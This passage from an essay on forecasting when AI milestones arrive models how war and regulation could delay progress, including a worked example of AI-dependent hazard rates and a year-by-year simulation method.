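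The same war could both slow AI and speed it up. The essay on Taiwan suggests that if leaders recognised the importance of advanced AI during a conflict, they might start secret national projects, but also attack each other's fabs and data centres. Suppose the loss of chips in a war delays AI by 20 months, and a crash programme has a one-in-four chance of shortening that delay by a year. The average delay is then 17 months. Extra money would help less in such a war than it did in the 1950s, because the chips it was meant to buy might not exist.

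### When AI changes the odds

So far we have assumed that the hazard rate doesn't depend on AI. That is reasonable for an earthquake, but less so for regulation, or for a war that a country starts because it fears a rival's AI.

Suppose the hazard rate is normally 3% a year but rises to 10% in the last two years before AI reaches some milestone, because governments can see the milestone coming.

| Milestone due in | Chance of a shock first, at a constant 3% | With 10% in the last two years |
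|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9% | 21% |
| 10 years | 26% | 37% |

The extra risk more than doubles the chance of a shock for the early milestone but raises it by only about 40% for the late one. Risks unrelated to AI mostly affect the late part of a forecast, but risks that AI creates also affect the early part, because faster progress brings the dangerous period closer instead of avoiding it.

A forecaster can include this feedback by simulating progress one year at a time. In each simulated year, the forecaster sets the chances of war and regulation from the current level of AI, then draws at random whether either happens. If one does, progress slows and the next year's chances change too. The spread of arrival dates over many thousands of runs already includes the feedback, so the forecaster shouldn't add a separate allowance for the same war.

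Regulation probably responds to AI progress more quickly than war does. Anthropic's chief executive has called for companies to slow frontier development, and Kaplan wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. A proposal like Larsen and Dean's becomes more likely to be made law as AI grows more capable. But rules based on compute can become less effective as algorithms improve. Anthropic once described 10^26 operations as a starting point for deciding which models to regulate, but has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, IT之家 reports. A forecaster who expects a limit on the size of training runs should therefore assume that it will delay progress less each year, unless lawmakers keep lowering the limit or also restrict experiments.
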